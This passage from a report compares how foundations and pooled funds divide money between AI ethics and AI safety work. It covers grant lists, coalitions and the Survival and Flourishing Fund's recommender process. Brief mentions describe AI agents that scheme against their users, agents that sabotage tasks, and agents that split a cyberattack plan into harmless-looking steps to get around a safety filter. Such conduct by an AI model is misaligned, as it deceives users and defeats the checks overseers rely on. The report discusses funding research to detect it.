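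This hope was not absurd, but the purchase differed from a safety grant. The money went to FTX's estate, so it did not pay for any research at Anthropic. Shareholders with such a small stake have little influence over a company, but they gain if it prospers. A funder that also pays the industry's critics should probably consider that financial interest carefully.

Omidyar Network's grants therefore match what it said in December 2023 much better than what it said in September. This may reflect a division of labor between funders rather than hostility to AI safety. AP reported that the group had refined its focus to fill gaps in AI philanthropy, and by 2023 safety researchers already had much larger backers, such as Open Philanthropy. A funder could believe that bioweapons are a serious danger and still conclude that its next dollar would do more good at the AFL-CIO. But dividing the work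 this way does little to bring the grantees together.

### Mozilla's case for open models

The Mozilla Foundation is a nonprofit that owns several companies, including Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser, and Mozilla.ai, which develops AI software. Only the foundation's grants and programs are philanthropy, though Mozilla.ai's products and the investments made by the group's venture fund may also be useful to people in AI ethics or AI safety.

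Mozilla had already supported the Algorithmic Justice League when it joined the ten foundations, and it named three of its projects as examples of work it would continue (Mozilla, 2023). The Responsible Computing Challenge trains technologists in ethics, Common Voice collects speech data to make voice recognition more inclusive, and the Open Source Audit Tooling Project helps people examine algorithms. J. Bob Alotta, who led the foundation's global programs, said the money would help replace a status quo of "profit before people, centralized power, and little transparency or accountability". This work is close to AI ethics, and none of the three projects is about severe harm from advanced AI.

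Mozilla engaged with AI safety through advocacy and convening meetings. In October 2023, just before the British government's summit, it published a joint statement on safety and openness, which argued that public access and scrutiny make AI safer. In 2024 it held meetings with Columbia University on the same theme. These activities can influence what safety researchers work on, but they are not evidence that Mozilla paid for safety research.

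Openness has something to offer both the AI ethics and AI safety communities. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, outside researchers can study it without the company's permission. One team can test it for bias against speakers of a minority dialect while another looks inside it for signs of deception. But anyone can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. How much this matters depends largely on the harm in question. Open models are a remedy for someone worried about a few companies controlling AI, but they may be a serious problem for someone worried about engineered pathogens.

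The other public-interest funders, which mostly support AI ethics, also disagree about the safety of open-source AI. Omidyar Network funded Carnegie Mellon's forum on open AI and supported EleutherAI, while McGovern gave the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000 in 2023 to coordinate efforts to "mitigate the risks of open-source AI". Mozilla has taken the side of openness. It has a commercial interest in the outcome because its companies build on open technology, although it supported open software long before the debate about language models began.

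The Mozilla Foundation laid off about 30 percent of its staff in November 2024 and closed its separate divisions for advocacy and global programs, which reduced its capacity for this work. Its 2023 plans are therefore a weak guide to what it has funded since.

### Packard's grants for the safety dialogues

The Packard Foundation has funded AI safety through two 12-month grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. Its grants database entry, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The recipient, usually called the Safe AI Forum, became independent of the research group FAR.AI in 2025. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) describes the forum's aim as advancing international cooperation on extreme AI risk.

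Packard had already funded safety research indirectly, since Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Packard and McGovern among the fund's philanthropic backers. Contributors to a pooled fund like this one leave the choice of projects to others, but Packard itself chose the Safe AI Forum for its grants.

Packard recorded the first grant under "Special Initiatives" and the second under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". On an optimistic reading, the foundation tried out a safety grant in a flexible budget and then decided that the subject belonged with its work on rights and democracy. That would be a step toward funding AI safety and AI ethics from the same budget.

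Packard may also have moved the grant simply because it reorganized its programs or because the special budget ran out. The grant halved at the same time, so the move does not clearly show that Packard gave the work a higher priority. Two grants under one heading also need not have come from the same pool of money, because the foundation could have set aside the AI safety funds in advance.

If they did compete, the change matters more than one would expect from the sums. A program officer who must choose between a voting-rights group and a dialogue on extreme AI risk faces the trade-off that critics in AI ethics feared. That officer is also better placed than most people to notice where the two kinds of work could help each other, for example in international rules that cover both surveillance and dangerous models.

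### McGovern's mixed list

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation in Boston publishes a list of its grants every December, with the amount and a brief purpose for each. Its *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023) lists AI ethics and AI safety grants under one heading, "Emergent AI + Society". The foundation gave $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $500,000 to the Brookings Institution's AI Equity Lab, which studies how to prevent discrimination by AI.

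It continued to fund both AI ethics and AI safety. In 2024, according to *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024), it gave the Algorithmic Justice League $250,000 to detect AI harms and help people obtain redress, the National Fair Housing Alliance $300,000 to test for racial bias where AI affects access to housing, and the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000 for work on the risks of large language models. The 2025 grants listed in *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* included another $400,000 to the institute for similar work, $500,000 to the ACLU Foundation for civil-rights policy and discrimination testing, and $750,000 to Amnesty International for its work on automated government and AI advocacy.

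Across the three years, at least 11 grants, worth $4.0 million, are clearly for AI ethics. Four, worth $2.2 million, are for AI safety, if the three to the Institute for Security and Technology count. A broader definition of safety would also include a $250,000 grant to the Munich Security Conference for foresight on global security risks from AI. These amounts are a small part of the $215.7 million in grants the foundation announced over the period. Most of its money pays for uses of AI and data in areas such as health, climate and journalism. One 2025 grant helps researchers use satellite data to find bark beetles attacking giant sequoias.

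McGovern comes closest of the four funders to supporting both communities regularly, but its grant lists include no project that joins them. The AI Safety Fund chose the experiments supported by McGovern's largest safety grant, so no one at the foundation had to weigh a safety experiment against a fairness study. The grants to the Institute for Security and Technology are a better test of whether McGovern itself chooses to support both communities, because it renewed them alongside its grants to the AI Equity Lab. Even so, the two recipients may have had no contact with each other.

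### What the grant lists leave out

| Funder | Ethics grants | Safety grants | Joint projects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omidyar Network (2024) | DAIR, $300,000; AI Now, $150,000; and others | None explicit; EleutherAI, $250,000, comes near | Alignment Assemblies, arguably | Omidyar Network Fund; Omidyar Network |
| Mozilla (2023) | Own projects on ethics training, inclusive speech data and audit tools | None named | None named | Mozilla |
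| Packard (2025–26) | Pledged support with the ten foundations in 2023 | Safe AI Forum, $450,000 | None named | Packard Foundation; Omidyar Network |
| McGovern (2023–25) | At least $4.0 million | At least $2.2 million | None named | McGovern's lists for 2023, 2024 and 2025 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the funders publish different details about their grants. McGovern gives a purpose for every grant, but Omidyar Network's website gives only names, sums, regions and dates. Even a stated purpose may not make clear what work a grant funds. EleutherAI and Data & Society both received "general operating support", which they could spend on almost anything they do. The purposes given for Packard's two grants for work on extreme risk do not include the words "extreme", "catastrophic" or "existential", so a search for those terms would miss both.

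Searching only the recipient column can miss grants, because small organizations often receive money through a fiscal sponsor, a larger nonprofit that handles their accounts. Omidyar Network Fund's return lists DAIR's grant under Code for Science & Society and AI Now's under Aspiration. McGovern's contribution to the AI Safety Fund is listed under the Meridian Institute, which administered the fund at the time.

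Omidyar Network's website lists a $250,000 grant to EleutherAI, approved in December 2023, and the tax return lists two payments of $125,000 to EleutherAI in 2024. These are probably the same grant, so adding the two records together would count it twice. The return does not list any of the four awards that the website dates to February and March 2024, including $200,000 for the advocacy group Demand Progress Action. Omidyar Network may have made them through a separate company, which does not have to publish its grants in the way the foundation does.

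Tax returns also appear late. An American foundation normally reports a year's grants the following May, or in November if it gets an extension, and Omidyar Network Fund applied for one for 2024. Its 2024 payments are a poor guide to what it supports at the end of 2026, especially because it has since changed its strategy and chief executive.

These lists are weakest as evidence of joint work, because each entry usually names one recipient and one purpose. If a fairness researcher and a safety researcher met at a funder's conference and later wrote a paper together, the entries for their grants would not change.

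## Pooled funds: who joined and what they paid for

Foundations also fund AI work jointly, and the totals they announce often combine money from two arrangements. In a pooled fund, several donors put money into one account, and recipients are chosen through a single process. In aligned grantmaking, each foundation makes grants from its own budget toward an aim the group has agreed on.

Suppose ten foundations together announce $100 million for AI. Each pays $1 million into a pooled fund and promises another $9 million in grants of its own. The fund has only $10 million, and the other $90 million may include grants that the foundations would have made anyway. Adding the announced $100 million to the foundations' own grant lists would also count most of the money twice.

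Whether foundations pool their money or only align their grants affects how closely a coalition can bring AI ethics and AI safety together. If a pooled fund is open to both fields, its managers may have to choose between a fairness study and a safety experiment. Foundations that only align their grants never face that choice as a group. Most coalitions formed since 2023 have rules that largely exclude one of the two fields. Humanity AI, a large coalition, mostly funds ethics work, and Packard is its only founder that has also contributed to the AI Safety Fund.

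### The ten foundations of November 2023

Ten funders jointly announced more than $200 million in November 2023: the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla, Heising-Simons and Open Society foundations, Omidyar Network, Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund. Their five shared aims, which included democracy and international rules, came from needs that Vice President Kamala Harris had listed the same day.

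In the announcement, which the Ford Foundation published, the ten funders described aligned grantmaking, with no mention of a shared account. They promised to align their investments, coordinate new actions and meet people from other sectors in 2024 to take stock.

The announcement doesn't show how much of the $200 million was new. The foundations gave no period for the spending and no figure for any one member. They also described their examples as "ongoing work" that built on years of investment, so a Ford grant from 2022 would fit that description as well as one from spring 2023.

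Two of the five aims could have included AI safety, but the foundations' examples for both were about bias, monopoly power and discrimination. One aim was international rules, which might cover dangerous models. The other, greater transparency and accountability, explicitly included interpretability, which in AI safety means working out how a model arrives at its output.

The plan lost its partner in government when Harris left office in January 2025. Its nearest successor is Humanity AI, which six of the ten foundations started that October with four new partners. Both efforts cover democracy and workers, but Humanity AI has no separate priority for transparency or international rules. In their announcements, Humanity AI's founders did not say how the earlier $200 million was spent, so it is unclear whether the ten foundations ever carried out the plan jointly.

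### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, by contrast, is a pooled fund. It began in October 2023 and has received a little over $10 million. Its donors are the four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn.

For its first round, in April 2024, the fund approached researchers itself and paid them to develop better ways of evaluating frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limits all funding to research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art, general-purpose models. This excludes a large part of AI ethics. For example, a study of a tenant-screening algorithm would not qualify because the algorithm isn't a frontier model, even though it can keep thousands of people out of housing. A study of racial bias in ChatGPT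 could meet this requirement, but it would have to compete under priorities that concern "safety-critical risks".

The second round was an open competition. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. It received more than 100 and chose 11, which together got over $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025.

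Most of the winning projects deal with severe misuse or with the control of AI agents. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that scheme, meaning they secretly pursue goals their users did not give them. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting biological threats made from proteins that mimic known ones. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University and the company Nemesys Insights are each studying how much AI helps people with cybersecurity tasks. These studies matter because a model that can explain an attack adds little danger if people do just as well without it.

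None of the 11 winning titles mentions discrimination, labor or surveillance. Synthetic content was the topic closest to AI ethics, because deepfakes already hurt people, but none of them is clearly about it.

The nonprofit Meridian Institute ran the fund independently until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by four AI companies, has managed the fund directly since then. This is an obvious conflict of interest, because the fund pays for independent research on those companies' models. Several of the 2025 grants pay for tests that could embarrass the forum's members, but they are only weak evidence of how the forum will handle the conflict, because the calls for proposals went out while Meridian was still in charge. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks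 in safety and security, so it is unlikely to fund fairness research later.

### Current AI and ROOST

Current AI and ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) started at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Current AI is a partnership to develop AI in the public interest, for example through open datasets and tools. It began with $400 million in commitments from the French government, philanthropies, and companies including Google and Salesforce. ROOST makes free software that helps online platforms find child sexual abuse material and other harmful content. Its backers include Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox.

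Google therefore supports ROOST and Current AI as well as the AI Safety Fund. But ROOST works on online safety, and Current AI works mostly on who can build and use AI. Neither was set up mainly to prevent severe harm from frontier AI.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million (about $20 million). The first backers included Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and two British public research funders. By February 2026, OpenAI had added £5.6 million, and Microsoft, the Australian government and several smaller funders had joined, bringing the total to £27 million.

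This was a lot of money for AI alignment. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million. (Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI.) According to the same article, one of the project's backers, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had its own £59 million AI safety program.

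The project pools resources more loosely than the AI Safety Fund. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic offered computing power, and some partners offered venture capital for companies with commercial products. But the research grants all went through a single selection process. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received funding.

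The winners come from an unusually wide range of disciplines. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying mechanism design to the control of AI systems. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing its "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

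The Alignment Project, a joint fund, drew researchers from other fields into AI safety by inviting them to work on a safety problem with their own methods. It could presumably have done the same with people who study discrimination. A sociologist who studies hiring, for example, knows a lot about how a sensible-looking target can produce bad results. But the disciplines the UK AI Security Institute names are mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and the seven advisers it lists are mostly computer scientists and cognitive scientists.

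The coalition may not last in this form. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### The call on multi-agent safety

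In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, offered up to $10 million for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported the call. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that most safety tests examine one model at a time and can miss what happens when many models interact.

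For example, an agent's safety filter may block a request to plan a cyberattack, but several agents could get around it by dividing the plan into steps that each look harmless. The funders want realistic environments for studying such failures, better theories of how groups of agents behave, stronger systems for identifying agents and checking their reputations, and methods for overseeing many agents at once.

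The call falls somewhere between a pooled fund and aligned grantmaking. Schmidt Sciences manages the applications, and all the partners can consider them. But each winning project is funded by a "specific party or parties", who may add their own conditions, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

We can learn more about the two fields from their list of excluded topics. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* excludes "agentic inequality and power concentration", which it describes as related to multi-agent safety but a distinct agenda. Suppose landlords negotiate rents through expensive agents while tenants can afford only weak ones. A project to detect collusion among the landlords' agents would be eligible, but a project to get the tenants better agents would not, even though it might help them more.

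The partners also exclude AI for democratic institutions and purely philosophical or policy-oriented work. Their limits keep out many of the questions that people in AI ethics would ask about AI agents. There is a fair case for the exclusions, since a $10 million call cannot cover everything and the partners say that people are pursuing some of the excluded topics through other channels.

They left in accountability, a central concern of AI ethics. In this call it mostly means technical infrastructure, such as records for tracing a failure to a particular agent. A civil-rights lawyer would want to know which company has to compensate the victim, and these records might be the best evidence available. A joint project on that question seems quite possible under the rules if it has a strong technical component. The partners planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026.

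### Humanity AI

Ten funders launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. They are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. MacArthur and Omidyar Network lead the initiative. According to the Associated Press' *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million*, the founders want to loosen AI developers' hold over the technology, and each must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security.

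The $500 million includes both aligned grants and a pooled fund. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages money for other donors, holds the pooled fund. By September 2026, after almost a year, the founders had announced just over $18 million in pooled money, less than 4 percent of the $500 million. They had awarded $8 million of it and set aside $10 million for an open competition. The pool may grow, but most of the $500 million will probably be aligned grants.

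An aligned grant can continue earlier funding, although the MacArthur Foundation described Humanity AI as a source of "new investments". When the initiative launched, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, told the Associated Press that the foundation was increasing its grant to the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, as part of the effort. Only the increase would be new money. Since each founder can choose one area, an arts funder such as Mellon could meet its commitment entirely through the humanities.

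MacArthur has published the clearest list of aligned grants, with eight grants totaling $10 million. AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics each received $2 million. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth each received $1 million, and Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group each received $500,000. The purposes range from measuring AI's effect on the workforce to a global forum on AI and social science.

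The pooled fund made its first grants in May 2026. Ten organizations received $500,000 each, and another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project that Data & Society leads on how communities can have a say in the use of AI. The project will begin with meetings in public libraries. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* counts 12 grantee organizations, probably because it includes Data & Society and its partner for the library meetings, the Digital Public Library of America.

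The table sorts the grants by their stated purposes, using the same definitions of AI ethics and AI safety as for the other funders.

| Recipient | What the grant is for | Field |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Policy research on AI's effects on labor, climate and government | Ethics |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Civil rights and civil liberties | Ethics |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | Accountability and repair for harms from AI | Ethics |
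| DAIR | Research led by communities | Ethics |
| TechEquity | Holding the technology industry accountable for its economic effects | Ethics |
| Data & Society (AI Civics, $3 million) | Giving communities a say over AI | Ethics |
| Pulitzer Center | Helping journalists report on AI | Partly ethics |
| Student Defense | Guidance for colleges that adopt AI | Partly ethics |
| Partnership on AI | Research shared by companies, academics, civil society and the media | Could include both |
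| Council on Foreign Relations | Policy analysis of major AI issues | Could include safety |
| Kinfolk Tech | Art, technology and collective memory | Neither |

The six grants in the ethics rows come to $5.5 million, more than two thirds of the total. None of the recipients works mainly on severe risks from frontier AI. The Council on Foreign Relations may well write about AI weapons or an arms race, but its grant covers "consequential AI issues" in general.

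The Partnership on AI is the most likely place for the two fields to meet. Its board includes members from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and all three companies or their parents are donors to the AI Safety Fund. Lori McGlinchey, who directs Ford's technology program and spoke for the foundation when Humanity AI announced the grants, is on the same board. A foundation would normally want her to stay out of the decision to choose the partnership, and her board seat does not mean that she took part in it.

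So far, the pooled fund has mostly supported its founders' existing contacts. AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society and the Partnership on AI all received money from Omidyar Network in 2024, and AI Now, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center are also on MacArthur's aligned list. AI Now's aligned and pooled grants under the Humanity AI name total $2.5 million.

### What the security priority covers

Of Humanity AI's five areas, security sounds closest to AI safety, but the founders' examples don't involve severe harm from frontier AI. They want to hold companies "to the highest standards to protect people", and they cite driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending. A driverless car hitting a pedestrian is a safety problem in the everyday sense, and unfair lending is a standard subject of AI ethics.

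Humanity AI's description of its work is broad enough to include grants for research on bioweapons or loss of control. At the launch, the founders also mentioned people's worries about national security.

MacArthur's $2 million for AI Now comes closest so far to safety funding. The MacArthur Foundation says the grant is for scaling up the institute's work on "national security and AI". This could mean the military's use of AI to select targets, which might do severe harm, or companies' use of national security arguments to avoid regulation. AI Now's other work is mostly about corporate power and accountability, so the grant is probably better understood as ethics research on a security subject. New America's $1 million for an international dialogue on "shared AI challenges" is similarly ambiguous. Packard's separate grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety are much more clearly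 safety funding, but the foundation's database lists them under its own programs and does not mention Humanity AI.

Humanity AI narrowed its focus when it opened its $10 million competition in September 2026. The competition covered only education, labor, and the arts and humanities, which left out security and democracy. Applicants could request $75,000 to $1 million over up to three years. Its *Open Call for Proposals* requires that the people most affected by AI define the goals and drive the work, and it excludes projects that are mainly research, so most technical safety research would fail both conditions.

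The competition has a sensible purpose. Beth Goldberg, who became Humanity AI's first executive director in July after eight years at Google's Jigsaw unit, called it an invitation to communities living with AI's consequences. It seeks applicants including people who have never thought they had a role in AI, and they would do badly in a competition judged on technical research. For example, a union can improve its members' lives by negotiating limits on workplace surveillance, without publishing anything.

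Some safety researchers could still contribute. Eligible approaches include audits and evaluations that focus on overlooked communities. For example, a teachers' organization might ask a safety laboratory to test whether a tutoring chatbot manipulates lonely students. Where a project relies on AI models, Humanity AI gives priority to models with openly published weights. This would suit Mozilla but could deter safety researchers who worry about open weights. Applications closed on October 21.

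### Who belongs to both kinds of coalition

The table below shows the funders that took part in more than one of the five main coalitions.

| Funder | Ten foundations, 2023 | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Multi-agent call | Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packard | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Schmidt Sciences | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
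| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ARIA | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Packard is the only funder that has joined pooled funds for both ethics and safety. The other nine founders of Humanity AI joined none of the three safety coalitions. McGovern and Schmidt Sciences, which fund some ethics work on their own, have joined a safety fund but did not help found Humanity AI. Apart from Packard, the same foundations repeatedly pool money with each other for ethics work, while Schmidt Sciences repeatedly does so with AI companies for safety work.

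Packard's position shows that a public-interest foundation can fund both AI ethics and AI safety without leaving either coalition, despite the bitter quarrel between them in 2023. Packard joined the ten foundations that November, and the Frontier Model Forum was listing it as a donor to the AI Safety Fund by the following April. Its support for both therefore began soon after the pause letter, when there was little sign of a reconciliation that could explain it.

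Packard's presence on two donor lists is little evidence of how the work is done. The Frontier Model Forum does not say how much Packard gave, and even a token contribution would have put it on the list. Different people at Packard may also have made the two decisions. A foundation without bioweapons experts has good reason to give to a fund that can find them, and the more it relies on that fund, the less its own staff need to learn about the subject.

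Joint membership would matter more if it changed what the coalitions do. For example, Packard could suggest a shared call for proposals or bring a reviewer from one fund to the other. Neither appears in the coalitions' published plans.

The eligibility rules are a bigger obstacle than the membership lists. The team imagined earlier would test whether a weapons filter blocks harmless questions in a minority dialect. The AI Safety Fund might accept the project if the team presented it as a test of safeguards on a frontier model, though the fund's remaining money is for narrowly chosen problems. The project would be ineligible for the multi-agent call because it concerns a single AI system. It would qualify for Humanity AI's competition only if speakers of the dialect led the work, the problem arose somewhere like a school or workplace, and the team planned to act on the results.

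## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's fairness track of 2025

Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the AI Safety Fund, also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks outside evaluators to recommend grants for him to make. In 2025, three of its twelve evaluators sat on a "fairness track", which let people who know AI ethics help choose the grants. The three evaluators directed $1.8 million of the $34.33 million that the fund recommended, and most of that $1.8 million went to groups that work on AI safety or the governance of advanced AI.

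### Why the fund has a fairness track

The fund created the track in 2024, together with a "freedom track", and kept a larger main track. In its *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024), the fund argued that a process relying on bipartisan consensus can neglect values that the left or the right tends to champion, even if everyone would benefit from them, and that reviewers who believe strongly in one of these values could correct for this. It gave this partisan divide as its reason and did not mention the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety. It also expected that making AI serve fairness and freedom would help to reduce future risks to humanity.

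According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), a society is fair when "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances". The track has four aims:

- to give the global majority, meaning people outside the rich Western countries, more power over the uses and risks of AI;
- to resist monopolies in advanced AI;
- to prevent conflicts and abuses of power that stem from unfair discrimination;
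- to include more kinds of people in AI governance and in the technology's benefits.

The fairness track overlaps only partly with AI ethics. The freedom track covers privacy, and therefore much of the research on surveillance, and neither track lists labor abuses. A group could qualify for the fairness track by working on who will control superhuman AI, even if it has never studied discrimination.

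The fund calls its evaluators recommenders, and the three for fairness were Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár wrote the study of the divide between AI ethics and AI safety. Solaiman works on policy at the AI company Hugging Face and had also served as a recommender in 2024.

### How the fund chooses grants

The fund calls its procedure the S-Process, short for "simulation process". It has six main steps:

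1. An organization applies. A "speculator", someone whom Tallinn or a fund adviser has chosen, can give it a small grant immediately, which also guarantees it a place in the round. Recommenders can add an applicant without such a grant, but rarely do.
2. Each recommender estimates how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. The estimates normally fall as the grant grows, because an organization spends its first money on what it needs most.
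3. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
4. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, stating how much he values letting each of them allocate a further dollar.
5. An algorithm uses both sets of estimates to simulate the grants.
6. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts, as he could in 2025.

*Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes the simulation from the viewpoint of a freedom recommender. The recommenders take turns, and on each turn the algorithm gives $1,000 of one recommender's budget to the applicant that recommender values most, given what the applicant has already received. It stops when the budgets run out.

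Suppose a donor has $80,000 and two recommenders, Ana, who knows AI ethics, and Ben, who knows AI safety. The donor values the first dollar Ana allocates at 6 points and the first dollar Ben allocates at 10. Each value drops by one point for every $10,000 that person has allocated. Ben therefore allocates the first $40,000, after which the next dollar is worth 6 points with either of them. They split the rest evenly, so Ben allocates $60,000 in total and Ana $20,000.

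The two applicants are an audit lab that tests hiring software for racial bias and a control lab that tests whether AI agents sabotage their tasks. Ana values the audit lab's first dollar at 10 points and the control lab's at 4, and Ben's ratings are the reverse. Each rating drops by a tenth of its starting value for every $10,000 the lab receives. All of Ana's $20,000 goes to the audit lab, because even its last dollar there is worth about 8 points to her. All of Ben's $60,000 goes to the control lab, because the next dollar there would still be worth 4 points to him, compared with 3.2 at the audit lab after Ana's contribution.

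The audit lab would have received the same grant even if Ben had rated it at zero, so an applicant needs only one keen recommender. But the donor could double that grant to $40,000 by giving Ana's judgment as much weight as Ben's, even if neither of them changed their mind about either lab.

The fund also adds a synthetic recommender, which uses the average of the other recommenders' estimates. In the example, it would value the two labs equally and split its money between them.

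This procedure protects minority views but removes a reason for the two fields to debate their disagreements. On a shared panel Ana would have to persuade Ben, but here she can ignore his objections, and the donor has to weigh her judgment against his. In 2024 the tracks also met separately, and Mowshowitz complained that he could compare notes with only two other recommenders.

Tallinn therefore keeps a lot of control over a process he designed partly to give up control. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) writes that Tallinn created the fund largely to take donation decisions out of his own hands, so that he would not constantly have to wonder whether the people he talked to were after his money.

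### What each track directed

The 2025 figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and the 2024 figures come from its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| Recommenders | Estimate for 2025 | Directed in 2025 | Average per person in 2025 | Directed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track (6 people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million | $11.78 million |
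| Fairness track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million | $2.26 million |
| Freedom track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million | $3.29 million |
| Synthetic recommender | None | $3.58 million | – | $1.69 million |

The round grew by about 80 percent between the two years, but the fairness recommenders' total fell by a fifth, so their share of the round dropped from 12 percent to 5 percent. In 2025 the average freedom recommender directed almost eight times as much money as the average fairness recommender.

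The freedom track seems to have worked largely as a second safety panel, so it is not good evidence that Tallinn prefers civil liberties to equality. The freedom recommenders' largest recommendation was $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations. When Mowshowitz asked in 2024 how much weight to put on freedom, the answer was some, but not to the exclusion of other factors. In 2025 his main priority was still organizations that help ensure AI does not kill everyone.

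### Two measures of fairness funding

The fairness money looks much larger when measured by the tracks applicants flagged. They could flag the fairness track, the freedom track, both or neither. Those that flagged only fairness received $3.6 million and those that flagged both received $10.71 million, for a total of $14.31 million, or 42 percent of the round.

The fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million, while applicants that had flagged fairness received $14.31 million. The two totals can differ greatly because every eligible application went to all three tracks regardless of its flags, so a main-track recommender could fund an application flagged for fairness and a fairness recommender could fund one with no flag. Even if all $1.8 million went to applicants that had flagged fairness, other recommenders and the synthetic recommender directed at least $12.5 million of the $14.31 million.

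Neither figure measures funding for AI ethics. Applicants gave up nothing by ticking a box, and a group working on loss of control could honestly tick fairness because a few people with very powerful AI might oppress everyone else. The fund did not publish which boxes each applicant ticked, so outsiders cannot check how many had a stronger reason to tick fairness.

The $1.8 million, by contrast, leaves out some funding for work on present harms, because other recommenders also supported such work. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against the damage done by social media and AI products, received $468,000, and the youth advocacy group Encode received $516,000. None of this money came from the fairness track. The fund warned that recommenders had crossed track boundaries substantially in 2025, "making the per-track distinctions less meaningful".

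### Where the fairness recommenders' money went

The individual grants are better evidence than either total. The fairness recommenders supported 21 recipients, and the table lists the 12 they directed the most money to.

| Recipient | From fairness recommenders | Total from the round |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $318,000 | $756,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | $195,000 |
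| Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab, Cornell | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| FAR AI | $170,000 | $919,000 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $154,000 | $311,000 |
| BERI-CLTC Collaboration | $141,000 | $141,000 |
| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | $131,000 | $328,000 |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | $116,000 | $149,000 |
| Centre for AI Security and Access | $111,000 | $325,000 |
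| ILINA Program | $79,000 | $369,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $48,000 | $783,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $43,000 | $719,000 |
| Nine others | $120,000 | $2,562,000 |

A recipient counts here as rooted in AI ethics if its AI work is mainly about present social harms. Only Wang's lab, which studies fairness in machine learning, clearly meets this definition. It received 9.5 percent of the fairness recommenders' money, or 0.5 percent of the whole round.

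A looser rule would also count groups that work on who has a say in AI or access to it. These are the AI & Democracy Foundation, the Centre for AI Security and Access, and ILINA, which supports African researchers working on AI risk. Including them would bring the total to $555,000, or 31 percent, although the last two belong at least as much to AI safety.

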